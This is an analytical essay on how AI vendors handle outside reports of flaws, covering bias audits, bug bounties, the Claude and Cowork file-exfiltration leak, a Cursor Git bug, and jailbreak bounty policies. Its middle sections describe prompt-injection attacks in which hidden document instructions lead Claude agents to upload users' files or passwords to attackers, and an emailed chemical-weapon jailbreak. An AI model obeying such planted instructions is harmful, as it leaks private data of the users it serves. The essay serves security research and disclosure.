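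Wood's post also described a test of more than 12,000 photos, with 1,000 men and 1,000 women from each of six ethnic groups. Amazon found no significant difference in accuracy. This result and the audit's can both be right, because Amazon tested its newer version and sorted people by ethnicity, which can hide errors on the darkest-skinned members of a group. The good results of October 2019 suggest that the newer version was better.

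### What became of the products

Improving the products' accuracy did not settle whether anyone should use them. Bengio hoped for government rules so that responsible companies would not be at a disadvantage, according to BloombergQuint's *Amazon Schooled on AI Facial Technology By Turing Award Winner*. This is the externality problem again, because a company that gives up police contracts loses the revenue, and its competitors can take the work.

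In June 2020, during protests across the United States over the police killing of George Floyd, IBM, Amazon and Microsoft changed their facial recognition policies within days of each other. IBM shut down its product and left the market. Amazon stopped police use of Rekognition for a year, and later extended the ban indefinitely. Microsoft promised not to sell the technology to American police until Congress had regulated it. Two years later, Microsoft announced that it would withdraw the gender and age labels, giving existing customers until June 2023 to stop using them.

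Civil rights groups, senators and shareholders all cited the audits as evidence in their criticism. But the withdrawals came more than two years after the first audit and immediately after the protests, so public anger about policing was probably the more direct cause.

The repair also created a privacy problem. In 2019 IBM released a collection of a million varied faces to help researchers reduce bias. The photos came from Flickr, and the people in them had never agreed to appear in a facial recognition collection.

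### What an academic earns from an audit

The first audit brought exceptional rewards for Buolamwini, then a graduate student. By May 2019, media in more than 40 countries had covered her research, and she was testifying before Congress. Companies had not paid for any of this, and she had not needed their permission or their agreement that the flaw was eligible for a bounty. Academics can therefore report flaws that bug bounties exclude, although they may face legal risk for doing so.

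The academic reward for an audit depends heavily on novelty. Deborah Raji carried out the second audit in the summer of 2018 as an intern at MIT, while still an undergraduate at the University of Toronto, according to U of T Engineering. That audit was also published, but it went beyond repeating the first by adding Amazon and examining whether naming companies led them to improve. A third run of the same test, showing that IBM had improved a little further, would have been useful to IBM's customers but hard to publish.

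Testing five products on 1,270 photos takes 6,350 requests, which would cost about $6 at a dollar per thousand, a typical price at the time. If running the test and writing it up takes a week, worth $3,000 in the earlier examples, the audit is still cheap by research standards. But a finder who expects almost no reward will not spend even that. Repeating a test properly can cost much more, because companies may have tuned their products to the old photos. The new photos need labels, and collecting them raises the question of consent again.

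Nobody seems to have a good count of how often researchers repeat AI audits. *Problematic Machine Behavior* (2021), a review of the field, describes several audits that grew out of Buolamwini and Gebru's work. One asked similar questions about five image-tagging products and again found worse performance on people with dark skin. Extending the finding to new products is valuable, but it doesn't show whether the old ones still have the flaw. Buolamwini and Raji's study stands out in the review because it measured whether companies had improved.

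Makel, Plucker and Hegarty estimated in 2012 that only about 1 percent of papers in 100 leading psychology journals were replications. Conditions in computer science differ, and an audit of a product that changes every few months needs repeating more often than most psychology experiments do.

More recent work suggests that follow-up remains neglected. For a study published in 2025, Ojewale, Steed and colleagues interviewed 35 people who audit AI systems and examined several hundred auditing tools. Many of the tools helped measure a system's performance, but auditors had much less help discovering harms or pressing for change afterward.

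Funding for American academics also became less certain in 2025. In April the National Science Foundation, which pays for much of the country's university research in computer science, began canceling hundreds of grants, many of them on diversity or misinformation. Research on AI bias is close enough to those subjects that some academics will probably choose a safer topic.

Outside auditors can test only what a company currently sells, which also limits follow-up. After IBM shut down its product, they could not check whether its last version had closed the remaining gap. Companies also replace today's language models often, so a paper that takes a year to appear may describe a model that customers can no longer use.

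### Twitter pays for reports of bias

In 2021 Twitter tried paying outsiders for this kind of finding. When a photo was too tall or wide for the timeline, Twitter's software cropped it around the part people were most likely to look at first. In September 2020 users posted examples in which the software cropped to white faces rather than Black ones. Twitter's researchers tested the software and reported in May 2021 that it favored white people over Black people by 4 percent and women over men by 8 percent. By then the company had begun showing most photos uncropped in its mobile apps.

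That July Twitter published the cropping code and invited anyone to look for further harms. Entrants had about a week. The prizes totaled $7,000, with $3,500 for first place, $1,000 for second, $500 for third and two special awards of $1,000 each.

Bogdan Kulynych, a graduate student in Switzerland, won first prize by generating artificial faces and altering them step by step to see what raised the software's score. Faces scored higher when they were slimmer, younger, lighter-skinned and more stereotypically feminine. The company Halt AI came second for showing that the software tended to crop out people with white or gray hair. Roya Pakzad, who founded the research group Taraaz, took third place with evidence that the software favored Latin script over Arabic.

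The entries were good value for Twitter. Even first prize paid for little more than a week of skilled work at the rate used earlier, and most entrants earned nothing, so reputation must have been a large part of the attraction. Entrants also identified harms that an audit of race and gender alone would have missed. But the contest is poor evidence that such prizes lead to repairs, because Twitter had already removed most of the cropping, and criticism of software it no longer needed was easy to accept.

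Twitter never held a second round. It had more than a year to do so before Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022, and it gave no clear public reason for the delay. About a week after the purchase, Twitter dismissed nearly all of the team that had organized the contest.

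## Claude's file-upload leak: a reported flaw reaches a new product

In October 2025, Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who blogs at Embrace The Red, told Anthropic that hidden instructions in a document could make its assistant Claude send a user's private data to a stranger. Anthropic closed the report within an hour as out of scope. It reversed that decision five days later, but in January 2026 released Claude Cowork, a new product with the same weakness. Twitter had invited criticism of software it had mostly stopped using, whereas this report concerned a feature Anthropic was about to build on.

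### How the leak worked

Claude can write and run code for a user in a sandbox, a closed-off environment that limits what the code can reach. In 2025 Anthropic let the sandbox connect to the internet, but by default only to a short list of approved addresses. Most belonged to services that supply software to programmers, and one was Anthropic's own.

Other companies' programs use that address to send requests to Claude and to store files with Anthropic. Each request includes a key, a kind of password, and any stored file goes into the account that key belongs to. Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* describes how an attacker could hide instructions and a key to the attacker's own account in a document. If a user asked Claude to analyze the document, Claude might follow the instructions, collect private material such as an earlier conversation, and store it in the attacker's account. One upload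 could carry up to 30 megabytes, or roughly 10,000 pages of plain text.

The sandbox checked where data was going but not whose account would receive it, so data could be sent to someone else's account at an approved destination.

Rehberger's attack worked on the first try. Claude then refused the instructions for some time, until Rehberger found a way to make them look less suspicious. He did not publish the exact text.

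The leak depended on two faults. First, Claude obeyed instructions from a document instead of from its user. This is called prompt injection, and nobody knows how to prevent it completely. Second, a rule in ordinary software let the sandbox upload files to any Anthropic account. Rehberger proposed changing the rule so that Claude could communicate only with the logged-in user's account. This would hardly make Claude less useful, because very few people want it to put their files in someone else's account.

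### The "model safety" label

Rehberger had submitted the report through HackerOne, which also ran curl's bounty program. Anthropic replied that its policy excluded the issue, which it considered a model safety issue. It thereby removed the report from the process in which an engineer investigates a flaw and the finder may earn a reward. Anthropic's documentation directed users to report problems with Claude's behavior using the thumbs-down button in the chat window.

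Such a label reduces the chance of acceptance to zero in the earlier formula for a finder's expected reward, so the size of the reward no longer matters. Many vendors exclude model behavior from their bounties in the same way.

The mistake is understandable, because the attack starts with a prompt injection and a person sorting through many reports may stop reading there. Rehberger argued that the default network settings were themselves a security vulnerability: "Safety protects you from accidents. Security protects you from adversaries." He was right about this flaw, because an engineer could correct the network rule without changing the model. His general distinction is too simple, though, since people who work on model safety also try to stop attackers.

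Rehberger had already published the attack when Anthropic told him that leaks of this kind were in scope, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude AI APIs Can Be Abused for Data Exfiltration*. He added the correction to his post on October 30, along with Anthropic's explanation that its process had gone wrong. But accepting a report does not commit a vendor to fixing the flaw by a particular date.

Anthropic had already warned in its documentation that someone could trick Claude into sending information to outsiders, and it advised users to watch Claude and stop it if it used data unexpectedly. Rehberger showed that the default setting, which looked safe, still allowed such leaks.

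### Cowork inherits the flaw

Anthropic launched Cowork on January 12, 2026, as a "research preview," at first only for subscribers paying at least $100 a month (Willison (2026)). Cowork does general office work, using files in a folder the user chooses. Anthropic said it had built the product in a week and a half and that its coding tool, Claude Code, had written all of it, according to The Decoder's *Claude Cowork hit with file-stealing prompt injection days after Anthropic's launch*.

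Two days after the launch, the AI security company PromptArmor demonstrated the leak in the new product. In its report, *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, a pretend user gave Cowork a folder of property documents and a Word file containing invisible instructions. Cowork then uploaded a loan estimate, including parts of Social Security numbers, to the attacker's account without asking for approval. This test used Haiku, Anthropic's weakest model at the time, but the much stronger Opus 4.5 leaked customer records in the same way in a second test.

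The flaw was the same as in October, but it now exposed folders on people's own computers. To use invented numbers, if a fix costs $100,000 and the vendor expects to lose $40,000 from leaks in its chat product, it leaves the flaw alone. If a new product raises the expected loss to $400,000, the fix becomes worth making, but the vendor will notice this before the launch only if somebody repeats the calculation. A team that builds a product in ten days on top of an existing sandbox could easily skip that step. Cowork launched just 79 days after Rehberger's report, so even Project Zero's 90-day deadline would not have expired.

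Anthropic at first emphasized that users should monitor what Cowork did (Apostol, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection*). By January 16 it had also promised to update the software. Its Cowork help page advises people not to share sensitive files, "like financial documents" (Anthropic). PromptArmor objected that the company was meanwhile encouraging people to let Cowork organize their desktops.

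Anthropic's own data show that user vigilance provides little protection. People using Claude Code approved about 93 percent of its permission requests and paid less attention as they saw more of them. Most were programmers, and office workers would probably do no better. In PromptArmor's demonstration, Claude never asked the user for permission.

### The repair

Anthropic described its fix in *How we contain Claude across products* in May 2026. Cowork runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer inside the real one. Requests from the virtual machine to Anthropic's address now pass through a checkpoint that accepts only the temporary credential issued for that session, so an attacker's key no longer works. Rehberger had proposed essentially the same fix seven months earlier.

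The fix took some engineering. Anthropic's servers can't distinguish Cowork's requests from those sent by any other customer's program, so the check had to go inside the virtual machine. But the fix used established techniques and did not make Claude any better at recognizing hidden instructions.

Anthropic attributed the discovery to a "third-party disclosure" but did not name the third party or say when it made the change. Willison identified the flaw as the one from January. The best available date comes from a blog post, rentierdigital's *Claude Cowork Steals Your Files*, which reports a partial update in mid-February. If that is right, Cowork's users got a fix about 16 weeks after Rehberger's report and a month after PromptArmor's demonstration. In its account of the Cowork change, Anthropic did not mention an equivalent change to the chat product in which Rehberger found the flaw.

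No technical advance occurred between the report and the fix, so by the test set out at the start, the obstacle was probably incentives or attention. Anthropic promised a fix within days of PromptArmor's post, whereas Rehberger's had led only to a change of label. Cowork was new and heavily publicized, and customers can easily picture a leaked loan estimate. But Anthropic may have started on the fix before January, in which case PromptArmor's post would deserve less credit.

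The checkpoint closes one route, but Rehberger warned that other approved addresses might allow similar leaks. Anthropic likewise concluded that approving an address approves everything a program can do there.

### Why prompt injection remains unsolved

The programmer Simon Willison named prompt injection in September 2022, after another programmer, Riley Goodside, showed that a line of text could make OpenAI's GPT-3 ignore its instructions. The name refers to SQL injection, an older attack in which somebody types database commands into a web form's surname box, for example. Programmers largely solved that problem by sending commands and data to the database separately, so that the database never treats a surname as a command.

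Language models have no equivalent separation, because instructions and documents reach them through the same channel. Ariel Fogel, a researcher at Pillar Security, told a conference in June 2026 that there is still no reliable way to make a model give one part of its input more authority than another (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*).

The first attackers typed instructions directly into the model. In 2023, Kai Greshake and colleagues showed that the instructions could also come from a web page the model read, so a user could become a victim by asking an ordinary question. The danger grew once models could send email and run code. In July 2026, four research teams broke AI agents within ten days, all through the same underlying flaw (Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*).

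OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'." *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how OpenAI looks for new attacks on its web browser. The company trained an attacker model that writes a hidden instruction, tests it in a simulation of how the browser's agent would respond, and revises it before making a final attempt. One attack the model found was an email that made the agent send a resignation letter to the user's boss when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI then trains the agent to resist the attacks that succeed.

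Training agents on more attacks doesn't always help. In research that Zorz (2026) reported on in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands*, agents trained this way became easier to hijack. A large collection may contain the same attack many times, so its size is a poor measure of how much an agent can learn from it. Filters on incoming text also have limits, and OpenAI has written that they usually miss fully developed attacks.

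OpenAI compares prompt injection to online scams, which nobody expects to eliminate. The Decoder objected that the comparison shifts responsibility from the vendor to its users. People can learn to recognize a scam, but only OpenAI can repair its models. The British banks in Anderson's comparison similarly shifted responsibility for disputed withdrawals to their customers.

Attacks on models nonetheless succeed much less often than they used to. In a test by the security company Gray Swan, single attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1 percent of the time, and attackers who could adapt over 100 attempts succeeded 5 to 6 percent of the time. If real attacks succeeded at the first rate, an attacker who got 100,000 people to open a malicious document in Claude would succeed about 100 times. Cowork's checkpoint would stop all 100 resulting uploads to the attacker's account,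 because it works whether or not the attack on Claude succeeds.

A model can also fail when the harmful request seems to come from its own user. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher emailed a colleague and persuaded them to paste a prepared prompt into Claude Code. The prompt looked like routine work but included a step that sent out the colleague's passwords for cloud services. Claude carried out that step in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic concluded that only limits on what Claude could read and where it could send data would have helped.

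Willison's rule of thumb for designing such limits is that an agent is most dangerous when it can read private data, take in text from strangers and send information out, a combination he calls the "lethal trifecta". Under Meta's version, an agent working without human approval should have at most two of these abilities. Fogel considers both rules helpful but incomplete, because some attacks need only two of the three. Following the rules can also make an assistant much less useful, for example if it can read email but not send any. Rehberger's remedy sacrificed unusually little usefulness because it blocked a kind of upload that almost no user needed.

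### Cursor: an ordinary bug that waited seven months

A report about Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, stalled in much the same way, although the flaw did not involve a model's behavior. Cursor relies on Git, a standard program for tracking changes to code. On Windows, Cursor looked for Git in several places, including the folder of the project the user had just opened. If an attacker had put a malicious program with Git's filename in that folder, Cursor ran it without requiring a click or showing a warning. The AI security company Mindgard demonstrated this by using the Windows calculator in place of a malicious program. The calculator kept opening new windows while the project was open.

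Programmers have known about this kind of mistake, called an untrusted search path, for decades. The usual fix is to run a program only from a fixed, trusted location. INCIBE, the Spanish cybersecurity institute, gave the flaw a severity of 8.8 out of 10 (*CVE-2026-63093*, 2026).

Mindgard, which found the flaw, describes what followed in *Cursor 0day*. It emailed Cursor's security address on December 15, 2025, and got no confirmation. After Mindgard asked publicly for a contact, Cursor's head of security replied that an automated step had failed and invited it to resubmit the report through HackerOne. Cursor's program closed the new report as out of scope. When Mindgard objected, HackerOne reopened it, reproduced the flaw and passed the details to Cursor. Cursor then stopped answering. Mindgard published on July 14, 2026, 211 days after its first email.

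Cursor defended its decision on scope in *Addressing the recent Mindgard report*. It argued that customers choose which projects to open and can turn on a setting that stops unfamiliar projects from running code automatically. It also pointed out that the attack worked only on Windows and only if the malicious program was already in the folder. It admitted that it should have answered Mindgard sooner. In an August update, the company confirmed that Cursor no longer looks for Git in the open project and told users to install version 3.13.25 or later.

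Cursor seems to have patched the flaw shortly before Mindgard published its article. Ofonagoro (2026) reported this in *Cursor Quietly Patches High-Severity Git Vulnerability*, and other press reports quoted a spokesperson who dated the patch to July 13. Mindgard wrote that the flaw was still present in the latest version it had tested. Both accounts can be true if that version came out before the patch.

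Technical difficulty cannot explain the seven-month delay. By Mindgard's count, Cursor released at least 197 versions in that time. It also repaired a different Git-related flaw by February 2026, after working with the security company Novee (Hackread's *Cursor AI IDE Vulnerability Allows Code Execution Via Hidden Git Hooks*). Manifold Security reported on July 20 that a project could run commands before the user agreed to trust it, and Cursor fixed the problem in three days.

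*Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Pre Trust* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Cursor still closed Manifold's report as having no security impact and published no warning. One of Cursor's reasons was that the user must first open an attacker's project. Manifold replied that opening other people's projects is what the product is for. Manifold has the better argument, because programmers open other people's projects every day, so requiring that step does little to reduce the danger.

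Cursor may have neglected the report more because it was disorganized than because it wanted to save money, since the first email apparently got lost when an automated step failed. Either way, the approaching publication gave Cursor a reason to act, and losing customers would have been another. In a forum thread titled *Request for official public advisory or changelog entry for the git.exe (CWE-426)*, one customer wrote that their security team had stopped using Cursor after the news and could find no official statement that the flaw was fixed.

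### What security firms gain by publishing

PromptArmor and Mindgard sell protection for AI systems, so a widely read article about a flaw is also an advertisement for them. On its article's page, PromptArmor says the article reached the top of Hacker News, a popular discussion site for programmers, and offers readers a free guide to Cowork's controls. The menu above Mindgard's article links to its testing services and product demonstrations.

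The return on such an article is roughly

expected gain = chance of wide attention × value of the new business

Suppose an investigation takes two weeks, costs $6,000, and has a one in five chance of attracting a customer worth $50,000. It brings in $10,000 on average, even if the vendor rejects the report and pays nothing. Security firms are therefore useful for finding flaws, because they will investigate ones that a bounty program excludes. But they make this money whether or not the flaw is fixed, and a firm that sells protection may even make more while the flaw lasts. MintMCP, for example, used the Cowork leak to promote a product that monitors what AI agents do.

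Firms' need for attention also affects how they report flaws. Mindgard called its finding "the vulnerability nobody seems interested in fixing," although Cursor was apparently fixing it that week. PromptArmor published two days after Cowork's launch, when interest was greatest. It justified the timing by noting that Anthropic had already acknowledged the risk and left users to manage it. This defense is reasonable because Rehberger had made the technique public in October. PromptArmor also disclosed that its main demonstration used a weaker model.

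Vendors have the opposite bias. Cursor stressed how narrow the conditions for an attack were, and Anthropic presented its leak as one of several engineering lessons without mentioning that it had first closed Rehberger's report. The most reliable facts are therefore those both sides accept, which in both cases include a real flaw and a slow response.

Attention is also an unpredictable reward. On September 1, 2026, Manifold published eight related flaws that let a project run an attacker's commands in seven coding agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and OpenAI's Codex. Four were still unpatched, according to The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026). *Opening the Folder Was the Exploit* (paddo, 2026) pointed out that Microsoft had fixed the same kind of flaw in its own code editor in 2021. Anthropic had fixed it in Claude Code in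 the spring, but it came back in June.

Other people had already reported five of Manifold's eight findings to the vendors. PromptArmor's article had reached the top of Hacker News, but Manifold's received three points and one comment there.

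## Jailbreak reports: who may submit them and who is paid

Anthropic eventually accepted Rehberger's report because the leak involved an ordinary security bug. A jailbreak often involves no such bug. Someone who gets a chatbot to explain how to make a weapon has not stolen a password or opened another customer's files, so the report doesn't fit programs built for software flaws. Most vendors that have taken a position on such reports refuse them.

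### What 264 vendors accept

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the reporting policies of 264 companies whose products rely heavily on AI. They took the companies from lists published by the market research firm Gartner and searched bounty platforms and company websites for their policies. They found no public way to report a flaw, not even an email address, at 96 companies (36 percent). About 40 percent ran a bounty program, and the rest took reports without offering money. Only 48 companies (18 percent) addressed AI risks in their policies.

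A company may accept reports of AI flaws even if its policy doesn't mention them. Cursor's policy did not, for example, but the company has patched some flaws that involved prompt injection. Under such a policy, a finder has to guess the chance of acceptance before starting work.

The companies that did address AI treated some problems very differently from others. Model extraction, in the table below, means copying a model or its secret design, for instance by sending it many questions. A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact.

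| Problem | Policies that accept reports | Policies that exclude them |
|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucinations | 1 | 6 |

The order roughly follows the vendor's share of the harm. When a model is stolen, the vendor bears nearly all of the loss, and Google cited protecting its intellectual property as a reason for accepting reports of extraction. A leak of customer data hurts the customers first, but they can sue or leave. When a jailbreak helps a criminal, most of the harm falls on people who have no contract with the vendor.

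The table also fits a more innocent explanation. Security teams have always handled flaws like data access and extraction, but not flaws like jailbreaks. The numbers are small and cover only policies that name the problem. A company that is tired of jailbreak reports has a reason to exclude them in writing, while one that welcomes them may never have thought to say so.

Vendors generally pay at least as much for the AI flaws they accept as for other software flaws. Of the 33 bounty programs that published rewards for AI flaws, 20 used their normal price list, nine paid more than they did for most comparable software flaws, and four paid less. The main obstacle for a finder is getting the report accepted.

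### The reasons vendors give

Eight companies excluded AI flaws if the finder could not show a real security impact, and seven described the behavior as expected. Five objected that the results were hard to reproduce, four accepted the risk as low, and two said they could not patch the problem directly. Google argued that jailbreaks affect only the user's own session and that preventing them completely may be impossible.

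Google's first argument is correct about its customers, since the person typing the jailbreak is the attacker and no other account is at risk, but it leaves out anyone the attacker goes on to harm. Piao and colleagues compare the vendors to spell-checker companies, since nobody expects a spell-checker to refuse to correct an abusive letter. The comparison works for jailbreaks that produce a rude joke but works badly for those that help with weapons, because a spell-checker does not supply the expertise.

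Attacks can be hard to reproduce, but a vendor can deal with this by setting a minimum success rate. When OpenAI (2026) opened a public bounty for safety problems in March, it required attacks that hijack a user's AI agent to work at least half the time. This makes reports much easier to check, but it also excludes an attack that works one time in ten, which could still harm many people if used widely.

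The argument that jailbreaks have no complete fix is harder to answer. OpenAI's policy described model problems as unsuitable for bounties because "they are not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly." But OpenAI and Anthropic both pay for universal jailbreaks, which defeat a model's safeguards across many dangerous questions, when they concern biological or similar weapons. Anthropic guards against these with classifiers, separate AI systems that check the main model's inputs and outputs. A company can retrain a classifier on a new jailbreak without rebuilding the main model. So developers have built a partial remedy where they wanted one badly enough.

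Vendors also have practical reasons to limit payments. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, cite research by one of them that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models. At $50,000 each, 200 of them would cost a vendor $10 million, and many would probably be variations on a few ideas. An open bounty would also attract invented reports like those that overwhelmed curl. These are good reasons to cap rewards and pay only for new methods, but they don't explain why a vendor would refuse to read an unpaid report.

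Rich Barton-Cooper manages research at MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, and has personally reported jailbreaks. Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for their developers before release. Both would benefit from looser secrecy terms and more demand for outside testing, so they are not neutral observers. But they know how developers respond to jailbreak reports, which few other people outside the companies can describe.

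### Policies and recorded incidents

Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI systems caused harm or nearly did. They linked 320 incidents from 2011 to 2024 to vendors in their sample. About 41 percent of these incidents concerned content that a system produced, with discrimination and toxic content making up 26 percent and misinformation 15 percent. Only 5 percent of the vendors accepted reports of such problems. OpenAI appeared in 26 percent of the misinformation cases, and OpenAI's policy listed such issues as "strictly out of scope."

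The comparison probably overstates the mismatch. Journalists and members of the public supply most of the database's entries, and they notice a chatbot's offensive answer more easily than a security flaw that a vendor quietly repaired. Vendors may also handle bad content through internal testing or complaint buttons, which the study did not measure. Bounties are also poorly suited to some of these harms. A vendor already knows that its model makes mistakes, so it would learn little from a single false answer and more from the error rate. Piao and colleagues therefore do not recommend that vendors accept all such reports, but they ask vendors to track these problems and share the data with outside researchers.

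### What OpenAI and Anthropic pay for

*Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (Axios, August 2024) reported that no technology company had a formal process for paying outsiders who found safety flaws in a chatbot's output. That month Anthropic offered selected testers up to $15,000 for a new universal jailbreak. OpenAI later set up a similar program, and both companies now run several bounties with different rules.

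| Program | Who may take part | Jailbreaks | Highest reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI security bounty | Anyone | Excluded | $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses |
| OpenAI safety bounty | Anyone | Excluded | $7,500 |
| OpenAI biology bounty | Accepted applicants | Universal ones that defeat a biology test | $50,000 |
| Anthropic private bounty | Invited testers | Universal ones, mainly for weapons | $25,000 (May 2025) |

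The largest rewards are for ordinary security flaws. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in November 2026 OpenAI more than quadrupled its typical rewards for medium, high and critical security flaws. SecurityWeek reported that OpenAI's safety bounty covers hijacked agents, leaks of the company's own secrets and ways around account bans, and pays up to $7,500 at the company's discretion. OpenAI may also reward other flaws if they lead directly to harm and have a definite fix.

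The biology bounty started in April 2026 as a contest on GPT-5.5. Applicants had to find one prompt that made the model answer all five dangerous questions, starting from a new conversation and without triggering OpenAI's moderation. The first to succeed would win $25,000. In July, OpenAI (2026) turned the contest into a permanent private program and doubled the reward. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and those OpenAI accepts sign a nondisclosure agreement (NDA). The NDA described in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) covered all "prompts, completions, findings, and communications."

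Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) announced rewards of up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of unreleased classifiers. The program ended on May 18, 2025, and four days later Anthropic moved the participants into another invitation-only program. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote a term that forbids participants to disclose jailbreaks, "even resolved ones," without Anthropic's express consent.

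Few people have won these rewards. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* describes an early round in which 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours trying to get a protected model to answer ten forbidden questions. Nobody found a universal jailbreak. At $75 an hour (the $3,000 a week in earlier examples), their time was worth about $225,000, and they were competing for prizes of up to $15,000. In a public round in February 2025, Anthropic paid a total of $55,000 to the four people who got through every level.

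Both companies grade the submissions themselves. OpenAI's five questions make the goal fairly clear, but OpenAI decides whether an answer is complete enough to count and how much to pay for a partial success. Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that participants never see the detailed criteria and that developers have a reason to rate jailbreaks as minor, because they like to advertise how well their models resist attack. A participant who disagrees with the grade can't show the evidence to anyone else without breaking the NDA.

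People outside the private programs have fewer options, and three Anthropic channels open to them offer no reward. Anthropic excludes jailbreaks and hallucinations from its public bounty, but the policy in force in May 2026 gave an email address for reporting them. Its *Public Vulnerability Reporting* page has also carried a form for universal jailbreaks that produce information about biological threats. The third channel takes cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 and requires no NDA. Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore go too far in writing that people outside the private programs have nowhere safe to report a weapons jailbreak.

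### Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division

Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division, formerly xAI, exclude jailbreaks and other problems with a model's content from their bounty programs, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. Google believes such problems need long-term work across several disciplines, so it directs users to the reporting tools inside its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these and found a thumbs-down button with labels such as "Offensive/Unsafe," which gave no confirmation that anyone had received the complaint, and a form for reporting illegal content. Neither had a place to explain how a jailbreak worked, which an engineer would need to know to block it.

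Piao and colleagues nonetheless counted Google and Meta among the nine companies that did most to support reports of AI flaws. Both companies explain in detail which AI flaws they want reported, and Google has a separate program for abuse risks. A vendor can therefore reject jailbreak reports even if its AI policy is among the industry's clearest.

SpaceX's AI division provides an email address for reporting problems with its models. In October 2025, when the division was still xAI, Barton-Cooper used it to report a universal jailbreak. The email contained screenshots of several very harmful answers, including partly redacted instructions for making a chemical weapon capable of mass destruction. Barton-Cooper received only an automated reply.

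This is one report, described by its sender, and xAI may have acted on it without replying. But a finder who gets no reply can't tell whether the flaw was fixed or the email was never read, and can't judge whether it is safe to discuss the flaw publicly. It is also hard to believe the contents were too trivial to deserve a reply.

### One finder's choices

Suppose a researcher already has a universal jailbreak that gets a model to produce biological weapons information. Writing it up would take half a week of the researcher's time, worth $1,500. The table applies the finder's inequality to five choices. All the figures are invented except OpenAI's $50,000 reward.

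| Choice | Expected reward | Reputation | Effort | Legal risk | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Join OpenAI's program and stay silent | $20,000 | $0 | $1,500 | $0 | $18,500 |
| Publish it | $0 | $8,000 | $1,500 | $2,000 | $4,500 |
| Sell it to a criminal | $15,000 | $0 | $1,500 | $10,000 | $3,500 |
| Do nothing | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Email a vendor that pays nothing | $0 | $500 | $1,500 | $500 | −$1,500 |

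The first row uses an assumed 40 percent chance that OpenAI admits the researcher and grades the jailbreak a full success. Joining is still by far the best choice at those odds, even though it requires the researcher to stay silent.

If the jailbreak works only on a model whose maker has no such program, the first row no longer applies. Publishing then benefits the researcher most, although it gives the method to everyone before the vendor can respond. A private email to the vendor is far better for the public, but it is the only choice that leaves the researcher worse off than doing nothing. Most researchers care about more than money, and Barton-Cooper did send the email. But a vendor that relies on such researchers will hear from fewer of them each time it fails to answer.

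Anthropic has argued that without a legitimate, well-paid way to report a jailbreak, a malicious researcher might sell it on the black market. Public contests are one legal alternative. The security company Gray Swan relaunched its contest in October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes for breaking leading developers' models, according to *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026). Such contests pay only for the attacks their organizers have chosen, so they help people looking for work more than people who have found a dangerous flaw by accident.

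The expected payoff looks worse before the research begins, when success is uncertain. If finding a jailbreak takes four weeks of work worth $12,000 and has a 30 percent chance of success, even OpenAI's program pays only $5,550 on average, $6,450 less than the work is worth. The researcher would need about a 65 percent chance of success to break even. Doubling the reward probably attracted some skilled people, as Google's 2024 increase did, but many participants must still be motivated by interest or concern about the danger.

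The vendor instead compares the cost of a fix with the loss it expects from leaving the flaw open. Suppose that blocking the jailbreak costs $300,000 and that the stricter filter drives away $200,000 worth of business by refusing harmless biology questions, for a total of $500,000. If the jailbreak stays secret, the vendor expects to lose only $200,000 from misuse, so it leaves the flaw alone. If the researcher may publish a general account after 90 days, bad publicity and pressure from customers raise the expected loss to $900,000, and the fix becomes worthwhile. A reward that requires a permanent NDA removes that pressure, so it buys the researcher's silence without making a repair any more likely.

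That conclusion is probably too cynical about the two companies that pay. OpenAI and Anthropic set up these bounties to test safeguards they were already spending money on, and a company that wants to improve a filter will often do so without a threat. Secrecy does more damage when a repair would be expensive or would annoy customers, because outsiders can't find out that the vendor has decided not to make it.

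### How long the secrecy should last

The case for secrecy is stronger for a weapons jailbreak than for most software flaws. People can use a published prompt within minutes, while the vendor may need days to update its filters. The same prompt may also work on other companies' models, including downloadable ones, and a patch can't undo a biological attack.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept most of this. They propose that NDAs still cover complete prompts and harmful answers but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or an agreed period. They would also let researchers tell governments and other affected vendors sooner. It is currently unclear whether someone who sells OpenAI a jailbreak that also works on a competitor's model may warn the competitor.

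A general description could still help an attacker by showing which kind of approach to try. The risk is greatest when the agreed period ends before the vendor has found a fix, and an extension would be reasonable for jailbreaks involving weapons. Permanent silence is much harder to justify for a jailbreak that no longer works. Anthropic gives other companies a deadline for repairing software flaws, but it gives participants in its private bounty no date after which they may speak. Its public bounty is somewhat more open, since researchers agree on the timing of publication with Anthropic, and the company promises never to stop them from reporting similar flaws elsewhere.

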